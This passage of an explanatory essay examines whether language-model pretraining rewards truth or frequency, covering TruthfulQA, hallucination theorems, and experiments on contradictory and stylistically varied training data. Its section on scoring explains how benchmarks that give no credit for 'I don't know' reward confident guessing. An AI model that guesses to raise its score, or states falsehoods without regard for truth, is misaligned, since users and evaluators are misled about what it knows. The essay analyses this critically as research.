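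A learner that treated a hundred retellings as a hundred witnesses would be almost certain of Richard's guilt. A learner that traced them back would find a handful of early sources, some of them from people who had reason to please Richard's enemies. Because Richard had a motive and controlled the Tower, the second learner could reasonably consider him the most likely culprit, but it should be far from certain. More retellings would not settle the matter, though a newly discovered document might.

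### Form and meaning

So far the learner has known what the reports mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They also point out that speakers can be mistaken or dishonest, so a learner that understood them would still have to find out whether what they said was true.

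Bender and Koller's main example is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to the messages of two English speakers until it can predict their replies, then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. When she asks how to use some sticks to defend herself from a bear, it fails because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller think more messages would not have helped.

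Some critics reply that the relations between words already reflect the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the lists of numbers a language model uses for words onto those an image model uses for pictures, accurately enough to find the right picture from the word. This is decent evidence that text preserves much of the world's structure. But when researchers make the map using words already matched with pictures, those matches supply the connection between words and things that the octopus lacked.

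Others point to computer code, where programmers often include assertions, which are lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to interpret such checks would have partial access to meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues showed that a perfect learner could use correct assertions to work out which expressions are equivalent, provided every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does in arithmetic.

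If values can vary with context, assertions may not be enough. In one class of languages that Merrill and colleagues constructed, programs compare ordinary numbers with a hidden quantity that may be finite or infinite. A learner that has tried every number up to a billion can't tell an infinite quantity from one slightly larger than a billion. Even the positive result assumes that every assertion is correct, which is reasonable for code that passes its tests but not for web pages.

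Ordinary prose may also contain clues to meaning, because people choose their sentences partly for being true and worth saying. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) considers entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". If speakers picked at random among the sentences they believed, a learner could infer entailments from how often people write sentences together.

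Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a version of this idea on real language models. They started from the theory that speakers avoid redundancy. Someone who has mentioned her two cats is unlikely to add that she has a cat, so a sentence entailed by earlier ones should be unlikely to come next. Entailment could be detected from the models' probabilities well above chance, but on the general datasets entailed sentences were more likely to come next, not less. People apparently repeat themselves more than the theory assumed. In samples of books, news and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them.

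This is much like the flipped solution to Dawid and Skene's model. The probabilities contained information about entailment, but the researchers needed labelled examples to learn which direction meant "entails".

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that a speaker's words can refer to something the speaker knows little about. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. It does because he got the name from a community whose use of it leads back to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words may refer for the same reason, since its training text comes from such a community. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*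 (2026) similarly argues that written language is more than empty marks because it comes from people dealing with the world.

If this is right, a model's words can refer to things even though the model has no access to the history that connects the words to those things. That answers the worry that its sentences are meaningless, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true, since a sentence can be about the right man, as Luke's is, and still be false.

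Sometimes the text leaves out what a reader needs to understand it. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure this using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the intended meaning *M* that remains after reading an utterance *U*. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the reader also knew the context *C*, and the last is the uncertainty that the context would resolve. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the uncertainty on the left side limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it trained on.

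They tested the limit on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun, so a line that literally reads "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" A simple rule that picks the pronoun in the line, or "I" if there is none, was right 85% of the time. Classifiers trained on the activations of six language models did little better, and the highest accuracy they calculated to be possible was about 93%. The limit is less severe when a corpus includes the rest of the conversation, since earlier lines can supply some of the missing context. But a claim such as "it works much better here" has no definite truth value for a reader who can't tell what "it" and "here" refer to.

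Researchers remain divided about whether text is enough for a model to understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some non-trivial sense. The disagreement matters less for sorting true claims from false ones. A system that reliably marked the arthritis claim as false would be useful to readers who know what knuckles are, even if Bender and Koller are right that the system doesn't know this itself.

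### Tarski's theorem

A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, published in the 1930s, can look like a more basic obstacle. It states that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic, with ordinary logic, can't define its own truth. Suppose a formula True(*x*) applied to exactly the true sentences of the language. One can then construct a sentence *λ* that is equivalent to the claim that *λ* is not true:

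$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$$

The corner brackets stand for a name of the sentence. If the formula worked, *λ* would be equivalent both to True(⌜*λ*⌝) and to its negation, which is a contradiction. This does not by itself show that a learner confined to language can never get at truth.

The theorem doesn't imply that. It rules out a formula that is correct about every sentence of the language, including *λ*, but a learner can be right about knuckles and kings without such a formula. Tarski also showed how to define truth for a formal language by using a richer one. More importantly, the theorem applies regardless of where a learner gets its evidence, so it would apply equally to the formal language of a logician who had watched the king die in 1649.

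## Does predicting the next word reward truth or frequency?

Developers pretrain language models to lower cross-entropy loss, and a model minimizes that loss by reproducing how often each continuation occurs. A perfect learner might recover a good deal of truth from a corpus, but developers don't pretrain models for that purpose.

Suppose 70% of the documents that answer the question about knuckles say that cracking them causes arthritis, and 30% say that it is harmless. Suppose also that nothing earlier in a document shows which answer is coming. If a model gives the false answer a probability of *q*, its average loss on the answer is:

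$$L(q) = -0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.7. Some other choices cost more:

| Probability of the false answer | Probability of the true answer | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.66 |

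A model that is nearly certain of the truth has more than five times the loss of one that matches the documents. With any number of possible continuations, the average loss is the entropy of the corpus's frequencies *p* plus a penalty for departing from them:

$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the documents. The loss therefore rewards a true answer only to the extent that the answer is common, and it would have favoured the truth if 70% of the documents had given the true answer.

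The answer a user sees also depends on how the program picks words from these probabilities. If the program draws them at random, the matching model gives the false answer 70% of the time. If the program always takes the most likely continuation, the model gives the false answer every time until the true answer becomes the more common one.

### Why models depart from the corpus's frequencies

No real model reaches this optimum for every claim. One reason is that a model has a fixed number of parameters to use for everything in the corpus. If the question about knuckles comes up in only a few documents, learning the 70–30 split instead of guessing 50–50 saves 0.12 bits on each of them, and the same parameters might save more elsewhere. Some models can't represent the right pattern at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an old type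 of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind".

The wording of a document also indicates what kind of document it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 documents are pages of family advice and 40 are medical pages, and that 54 of the advice pages and 16 of the medical pages give the false answer. The overall share of false answers is still 70%. A model that can tell the two kinds apart lowers its loss from 0.88 bits to 0.67 by giving the false answer a probability of 90% on advice pages and 40% on medical pages. Its most likely answer is then true on a medical page and false on an advice page, so the answer a user gets depends on which kind of page the question resembles.

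Finally, a model can generalise across related facts. One that has learned how to multiply can predict products without storing each one, and may give the right answer even where most of the corpus's few examples are wrong. Memorising those errors would take capacity and barely improve its predictions. It's less clear that generalising helps a model judge whether cracking knuckles is harmful. The model might infer from other pages about joints that it's harmless, but it might also learn that parents' warnings tend to be exaggerated and then deny that staring at the sun damages the eyes. Researchers have tested whether models favour correct claims when a corpus contains true and false versions equally often.

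### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

If models learn frequencies, better models should repeat popular mistakes more often. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test this. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They first tested candidate questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

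The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. 58% of its answers were true, compared with 94% of a person's. These scores understate the gap, because "I have no comment" counts as true. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that raised its truthfulness score mostly made it more evasive.

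Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The larger models' lower scores could have other explanations. Small models might score well only because their answers say so little, and the largest GPT-3 would score lower because the test left out many of the questions it could answer. But larger models also did worse at choosing between answers that Lin and colleagues had written, where vagueness doesn't help. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, though nobody had filtered the questions against it. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.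 This is good evidence that the large models were repeating misconceptions and not just failing because of odd phrasing.

In 2021, Lin and colleagues thought that making such models five times larger was unlikely to raise their scores dramatically, and that training them to do something other than imitate text was more promising. They were right about the training. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) report in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human performance on a version with two options per question. They attribute this partly to post-training aimed at truthfulness.

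However, they also report that larger models now seem to do better even without post-training, though they are unsure whether this holds for free answers or for the two-option version. Larger models could improve in this way even if pretraining still doesn't reward truth. They may be better at recognising that a question about smashed mirrors usually comes from somebody about to debunk a superstition. Their training data may also have included the test. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that training data have been contaminated with material from TruthfulQA.

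### What weakens the test now

Many people run TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, a format that can reward test-taking skill. In the original version, each question had one correct option and several wrong ones, some of which paraphrased each other. Since only one option could be correct, a model could rule out any two that said the same thing without knowing anything about the subject. Lin, Chua and Evans introduced a version with two options to prevent this. Nearly all the models they compared did better with two options than with the longer list, which suggests that the models had not relied much on this kind of elimination.

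In the two-option version, the problem is that an answer's wording hints at whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that isn't given the questions picks the true answer 68.9% of the time using six features, such as the answer's length and how much it hedges. That is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. The classifier and the models were doing different tasks, which weakens the comparison, but it still makes a score of 65% or 70% hard to interpret.

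Style can also lower the scores of true answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that scored a random true answer above a random false one only 31% of the time. The false answers were short and confident, which is apparently why the program scored them higher.

Removing the pairs with the strongest cues to the answer leaves 476 of the 790, and the classifier's accuracy on these falls to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models stays nearly the same (rank correlation 0.915), so their scores probably don't depend mainly on these cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends another solution: letting a model answer freely, without options, and using a second model to compare its answer with the answer key. The rankings of several models change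 significantly under this method.

Some researchers also use only a small part of TruthfulQA. *TriEval* (2026) uses the first 60 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points. The test is still good evidence that pretraining taught models of GPT-3's generation to repeat misconceptions, but it's a poor way to compare the best models of 2026.

### False statements from a corpus of truths

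Language models can repeat popular misconceptions, but they can also invent a date or a book title that appears nowhere in their training data. Researchers usually call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that under certain conditions a good predictor will hallucinate even if every statement in its training data is true.

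They use the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a corpus contains a million posts like this, all true, and half of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next post will describe a lunch that isn't in the corpus. The estimate is the share of posts whose lunch appears exactly once, which here is one half. The reasoning is that each of those posts would be new to someone who had read all the others.

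A model that only repeated lunches from its corpus would give any new lunch a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite when one appeared. To predict well, a model has to reserve about half of its probability for lunches that aren't in the corpus. But the corpus doesn't show which of these took place, and possible lunches vastly outnumber real ones, so about half of the posts the model generates will describe lunches that never happened.

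In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, so the last term is tiny for a large corpus. The term before it is small if falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a particular probability appear in real text about that often, on average.

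The theorem also requires that the facts be arbitrary, so that nothing in the corpus makes one unseen lunch more likely to be real than another. A man who eats the same sandwich every day doesn't meet this condition, because a model could learn his habits, and arithmetic doesn't meet it at all. The theorem doesn't explain why models invent academic references, since most real papers are mentioned many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might be the cause of those errors.

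Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a collection that is half true statements and half random errors, and let the model call a statement valid if it gives it more than a certain probability. Then, for statements produced without a prompt:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

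The left side is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err<sub>class</sub> is the share of the collection that it misclassifies. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and erroneous statements. Suppose the model has learned nothing about anyone's birthday and gives every date the same low probability. It then classifies every date as false, including the true ones that make up half the collection, so it misclassifies half. The formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

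The last term, *δ*, is a weak measure of miscalibration, and minimizing the pretraining loss pushes it towards zero. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 50% of real text, but the model gives them 60% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities down a little would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment can't have such a gap at a minimum of the loss.

According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. But their formal theorem uses the share of mentions, not the share of facts. If the corpus gives 80 people's birthdays ten times each and 20 people's once, the single mentions are 20 of 820, or 2.4%. Ignoring small corrections, the error rate is at least 2.4% when people ask about each birthday in proportion to how often the corpus mentions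 it. It could be much higher if they ask about each person equally often.

These results don't make hallucinations inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict text very badly, and both theorems are about programs that predict text well. Post-training can sacrifice some calibration to reduce false statements, and GPT-4 did become less calibrated after post-training.

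### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers think models still behave like this after post-training partly because of how people score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

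They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises a model's score on average only if *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine, so a model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering. A test with no penalty for mistakes can reward guessing. TruthfulQA in its original form has the opposite fault, since a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

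The argument about scoring convincingly shows that a developer who wants to do well on these benchmarks has a reason to train models to guess, but it can't show how much of the guessing comes from that incentive.

### How often a model must meet a fact

The theorems give no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, but in practice a fact usually has to appear many more times before a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that the frequency of a fact in the pretraining corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. The relationship holds across languages, appears early in training and gets stronger over time.

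A model doesn't seem to learn a fact after any particular number of mentions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, so the paper measures how recall varies with the number of encounters instead of looking for a threshold. *LMEnt* (2025) tests a model with about a billion parameters every 20,000 training steps. The model recalled frequent facts better, but it kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout training, and frequency alone did not explain which facts it learned or forgot.

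The kind of mention matters too. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tests how closely a simple linear formula can reproduce the way a model gets from one name to a related one, such as from a country to its largest city. The fit correlates more strongly with how often the two names appear together (0.82) than with how often the first (0.66) or the second (0.59) appears. The two larger models needed far fewer joint appearances for a close fit than the smallest one did, but three models are too few to show that size explains the difference.

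Repeating one sentence is also a poor way to teach a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments that taught existing models new facts through further training. Models trained on the same statement over and over could often give roughly correct answers to questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others, but by a strict standard they did worse than models trained on varied wordings of the fact. A thousand copies of one column about knuckles might therefore teach a model less than their number suggests, while a myth that people retell in their own words has the variety that helps a model learn it.

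These studies mostly count mentions of correct facts. They show that frequency helps a model learn the truth when the corpus is accurate, and presumably it helps a model learn falsehoods in the same way.

### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that we should call a chatbot's false statements "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. Lying requires trying to misrepresent what one believes, and hallucinating suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has gone wrong. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, but need not be wrong about the facts or deceive anyone about them. A student who writes a confident essay about a novel they haven't read is bullshitting even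 if every sentence happens to be true.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They think ChatGPT clearly produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They are more cautious about hard bullshit, and a published *Correction* (2024) retains their remark that they are not confident chatbots have any intentions at all.

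The mathematics of pretraining supports much of the charge that language models produce bullshit, meaning statements made without regard for truth. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, and a model uses the same procedure to invent a lunch for Alexa Wilkins as to report one correctly. Better accuracy wouldn't refute the charge, because such statements can still be true.

One reply is that a model can learn to track something its training objective doesn't specify. The loss has no term for multiplication, but a model that multiplies correctly predicts text better than one that doesn't. If tracking what is true also helps with prediction, a model may learn to do that too. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which a model's internal activations helped to identify its own hallucinations. Hicks and colleagues could answer that having information about what is true is not the same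 as caring about it, since a good liar has that information too.

Another reply is that developers also post-train ChatGPT, partly to make it more truthful. Lin, Chua and Evans think this substantially but imperfectly improves what they call a model's truthful orientation. A printed encyclopedia has no concern for truth, yet nobody calls it bullshit, because its editors check what goes into it. If a chatbot can't have concerns of its own, it seems fairer to ask whether the process that shaped its answers responded to truth. Pretraining responds to what people wrote, and post-training responds to truth only where human or automated graders can recognise it.

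It is therefore correct to call the pretraining loss indifferent to truth, but too strong to say the same of every model trained with it. Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show how far a particular model's answers depend on truth rather than frequency, because the true answer to most of these questions is also the common one.

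## Given contradictory claims, does a model favour the correct one?

One way to separate truth from frequency is to train a model on a corpus in which correct and incorrect answers are equally common. In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) did this with 5,000 generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then trained small language models from scratch on this corpus alone.

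One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, so a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent, meaning every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. For example, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5.

### Why the usual test flatters a model

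Researchers usually check whether a model gives more probability to the correct answer or to one particular wrong answer. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct answer gets the higher probability. With random errors, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model had a pair accuracy of 87.4%, which seems like a strong preference for correct answers.

But suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and that there are ten ways to get a certain problem wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution beats any single error by ten to one, so the model wins the comparison, even though it gives wrong solutions as much probability in total as the correct one. To avoid this, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the possible errors:

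$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

For the model just described, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that simply reproduces the corpus's frequencies scores 50% however many forms the errors can take. Krestnikov could calculate the share because a program had made the errors, and he could list every error it might have made, an average of 12 per problem. These are the averages over four training runs:

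| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors, but only by nine percentage points more than chance, whereas its pair accuracy was 37 points above chance. It had no such preference when the errors were coherent. The scores for coherent errors are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter texts higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%.

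The low shares for the smaller models don't mean that they preferred errors. A small model gives some probability to nearly any plausible string, so adding up more strings counts more of this stray probability. Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be close to 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest model but 64.1% for the smallest. Small models may therefore have had a preference that this measure can't detect. In a second corpus, which did not pair a correct and a wrong solution for each problem, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

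### What happens when errors outnumber correct answers

A model can favour a coherent error over the truth if the error is more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and with 80%, it did so in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would have preferred the more common answer every time, so the 72% probably reflects the imprecision of a very small model rather than a tendency to favour the truth.

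Random errors had less effect. Krestnikov trained the 86-million-parameter model on corpora with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. Matching the frequencies would have given correct shares of 50%, 33% and 20%, but the shares were 56%, 45% and 36%. The model therefore still favoured correct solutions relative to their frequency when four out of five solutions were wrong, though this result comes from only two training runs.

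Random errors also do less damage than coherent errors to the answers a model generates. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next token, the model trained with random errors got 52.8% of the problems right, and the model trained with coherent errors got 35.5%. Some of this gap may exist only because random errors divide the probability among many wrong answers. A correct answer with 40% of the probability is still the most likely answer if the other 60% is spread evenly over a dozen errors, but not if it all goes to one. For much the same reason, a majority vote is more reliable when the voters' mistakes are unrelated.

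### Is truth easier to compress?

Krestnikov began with the idea that a model might favour the truth because it is easier to compress than random errors. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely text takes fewer bits to store. A few rules of algebra are enough to reproduce all the correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. Coherent errors also follow from a short rule, so they should be as easy to store as the truth. If this is right, a model should assign less probability to a false system the longer its description is.

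In the first version of the preprint, his main evidence was an experiment with several false rules. Each problem in the corpus used one of them, chosen at random, so a model had to store more rules and also which rule went with which problem. Adding a second rule raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, and with ten rules it reached 90%. But with two rules, the probability of a wrong answer is split between two possible answers. The correct answer's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule did not make the correct answer more likely.

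He then tried a false rule that multiplied two numbers correctly and added an offset from a table. The first number determined which entry to use, so each problem still had only one false answer, but a longer table took more memory. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share against that one false answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the 86-million model. Its share against every answer the table could have produced fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model apparently hadn't learned the longer tables well and was spreading its probability over their entries.

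Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models reject false systems more strongly when those systems take longer to describe. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push models below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The paper's title still mentions compression, but he now treats compression as the idea that motivated the experiments, not as a mechanism he has measured.

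The table experiment also produced an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. A table with one entry adds the same number every time, so the error is coherent, but the correct share was still above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest model to 55.6% in the largest. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. Perhaps those steps gave the model extra training on correct arithmetic, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. His results therefore don't show that models favour every coherent falsehood as often as the truth.

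### Errors that a model can learn to predict

His best evidence about what matters comes from a later experiment with larger models, in which he kept the list of possible errors the same and varied how the corpus chose among them. In one corpus the choice was random. In another, a visible digit of the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the correct product. Suppose, for instance, that a final digit of 3 means adding 7. The corpus would then give 14 × 23 as 329 instead of 322, and a model could learn to predict this error from the 3. He also trained models on a single false rule, for comparison. The correct shares on problems that were not in the training data were:

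| How the corpus chose the false answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Offset chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

A model that matched the frequencies would score between 50% and 51.3%, depending on how one treats a few problems whose wrong answers coincide. Models trained on random errors scored above this range at every size, and models that could learn to predict the error from one digit scored below it. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the score at 474 million parameters rose to about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the errors still followed a strict rule, but no model learned it, so the score was about the same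 as for random errors, at 54.8%. The comparison is imperfect because this rule drew on a longer list of errors than the ten offsets.

The correct answer was still more likely than the false answer that the digit pointed to, so the scores below 50% don't show a preference for falsehood. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer had about 65% of the two answers' combined probability. Combining the averages gives very roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for that false answer and 33% for all other errors. The predictable errors may have made the correct answer less likely without concentrating probability on the false one. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities, so he can't tell whether this happened. The training problems also differed between the corpora, so one set of models may have learned multiplication better.

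The model's design may matter too. These larger models used a newer architecture, Qwen3, whereas a 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design had a share of only 51.2% with random errors. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

### Formal style

In these experiments both solutions came in the same style and from no particular source. On the web, true and false claims often look different, and a model might use the difference to choose between them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two versions of their biography, which disagreed about their date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. The versions also differed in style. For example, one might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. Each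 version was written out in five different wordings. The researchers trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-2, on both versions, then used short test sentences to check which one it gave a higher probability.

LLaMA-2 preferred the newspaper version to the novel in 63.9% of cases and to a social media post in 60.7%. It preferred correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones in 59.5%, and had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). The preference for newspapers was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, which suggests that it did not arise simply because the plain test sentences resembled newspaper prose. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the fact. Pythia preferred newspapers to social media in 77.3% of cases, and LLaMA-2's preference for newspapers over novels was 80.1% for birth dates but 55.0%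 for employers.

Pair comparisons are reasonable here because the corpus treats the two versions alike. But nobody was really born in either place, so the experiment measures a preference for formal text, not for truth. Formality would help a model find the truth only if formal writers are more often right, as they probably are about most subjects.

Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour styles whose claims tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that published contradictory biographies of the same people. For some of these people, they added further biographies with no named source, nine out of ten of which agreed with the first group. The remaining people had only one biography from each group, but the model came to favour the first group's version for them too. When the extra biographies were evenly divided, it had no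 preference.

They could also reverse the preference for formal style. When the additional biographies mostly agreed with the novels, the model came to prefer novels to newspapers. This is good evidence that agreement with other text can create such preferences, but it comes only from further training on artificial data. The researchers couldn't afford to test whether the original preference arose the same way during pretraining.

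A model that learns to treat agreement with the majority as a sign of reliability can be misled when the majority is wrong, as the farmers in a cascade were. If most of a corpus repeats one myth, the sources that repeat it will look reliable, and the model may then favour their claims about other things.

### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied this kind of trust more directly. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on two kinds of text. Definitions linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which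 served as source names. Definitions from the first source always matched the answers, while those from the second never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

In a second stage, the model learned new definitions from both sources, without any questions and answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded treating the sources differently, but when asked about the new aliases, the model still answered more in line with the definitions from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

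The effect was larger in larger models and also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. It grew as the sources differed more in accuracy. When the first source was right 95% of the time and the second was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on the first source's occasional false definitions than on the second's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. What a model has learned about a source's reliability can therefore override evidence about a particular claim.

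The researchers don't fully understand why this happens. Each training example nudges the model's parameters in some direction. They found that the nudge from a reliable source's definition was more closely aligned with the nudges from questions about the same alias, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. They also trained probes to tell from the model's activations which source had defined an alias, but the probes failed, so the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers. It seems to have absorbed one source's claims more fully during training without keeping a readable record of where they came from, much as people can remember a claim after forgetting who made it.

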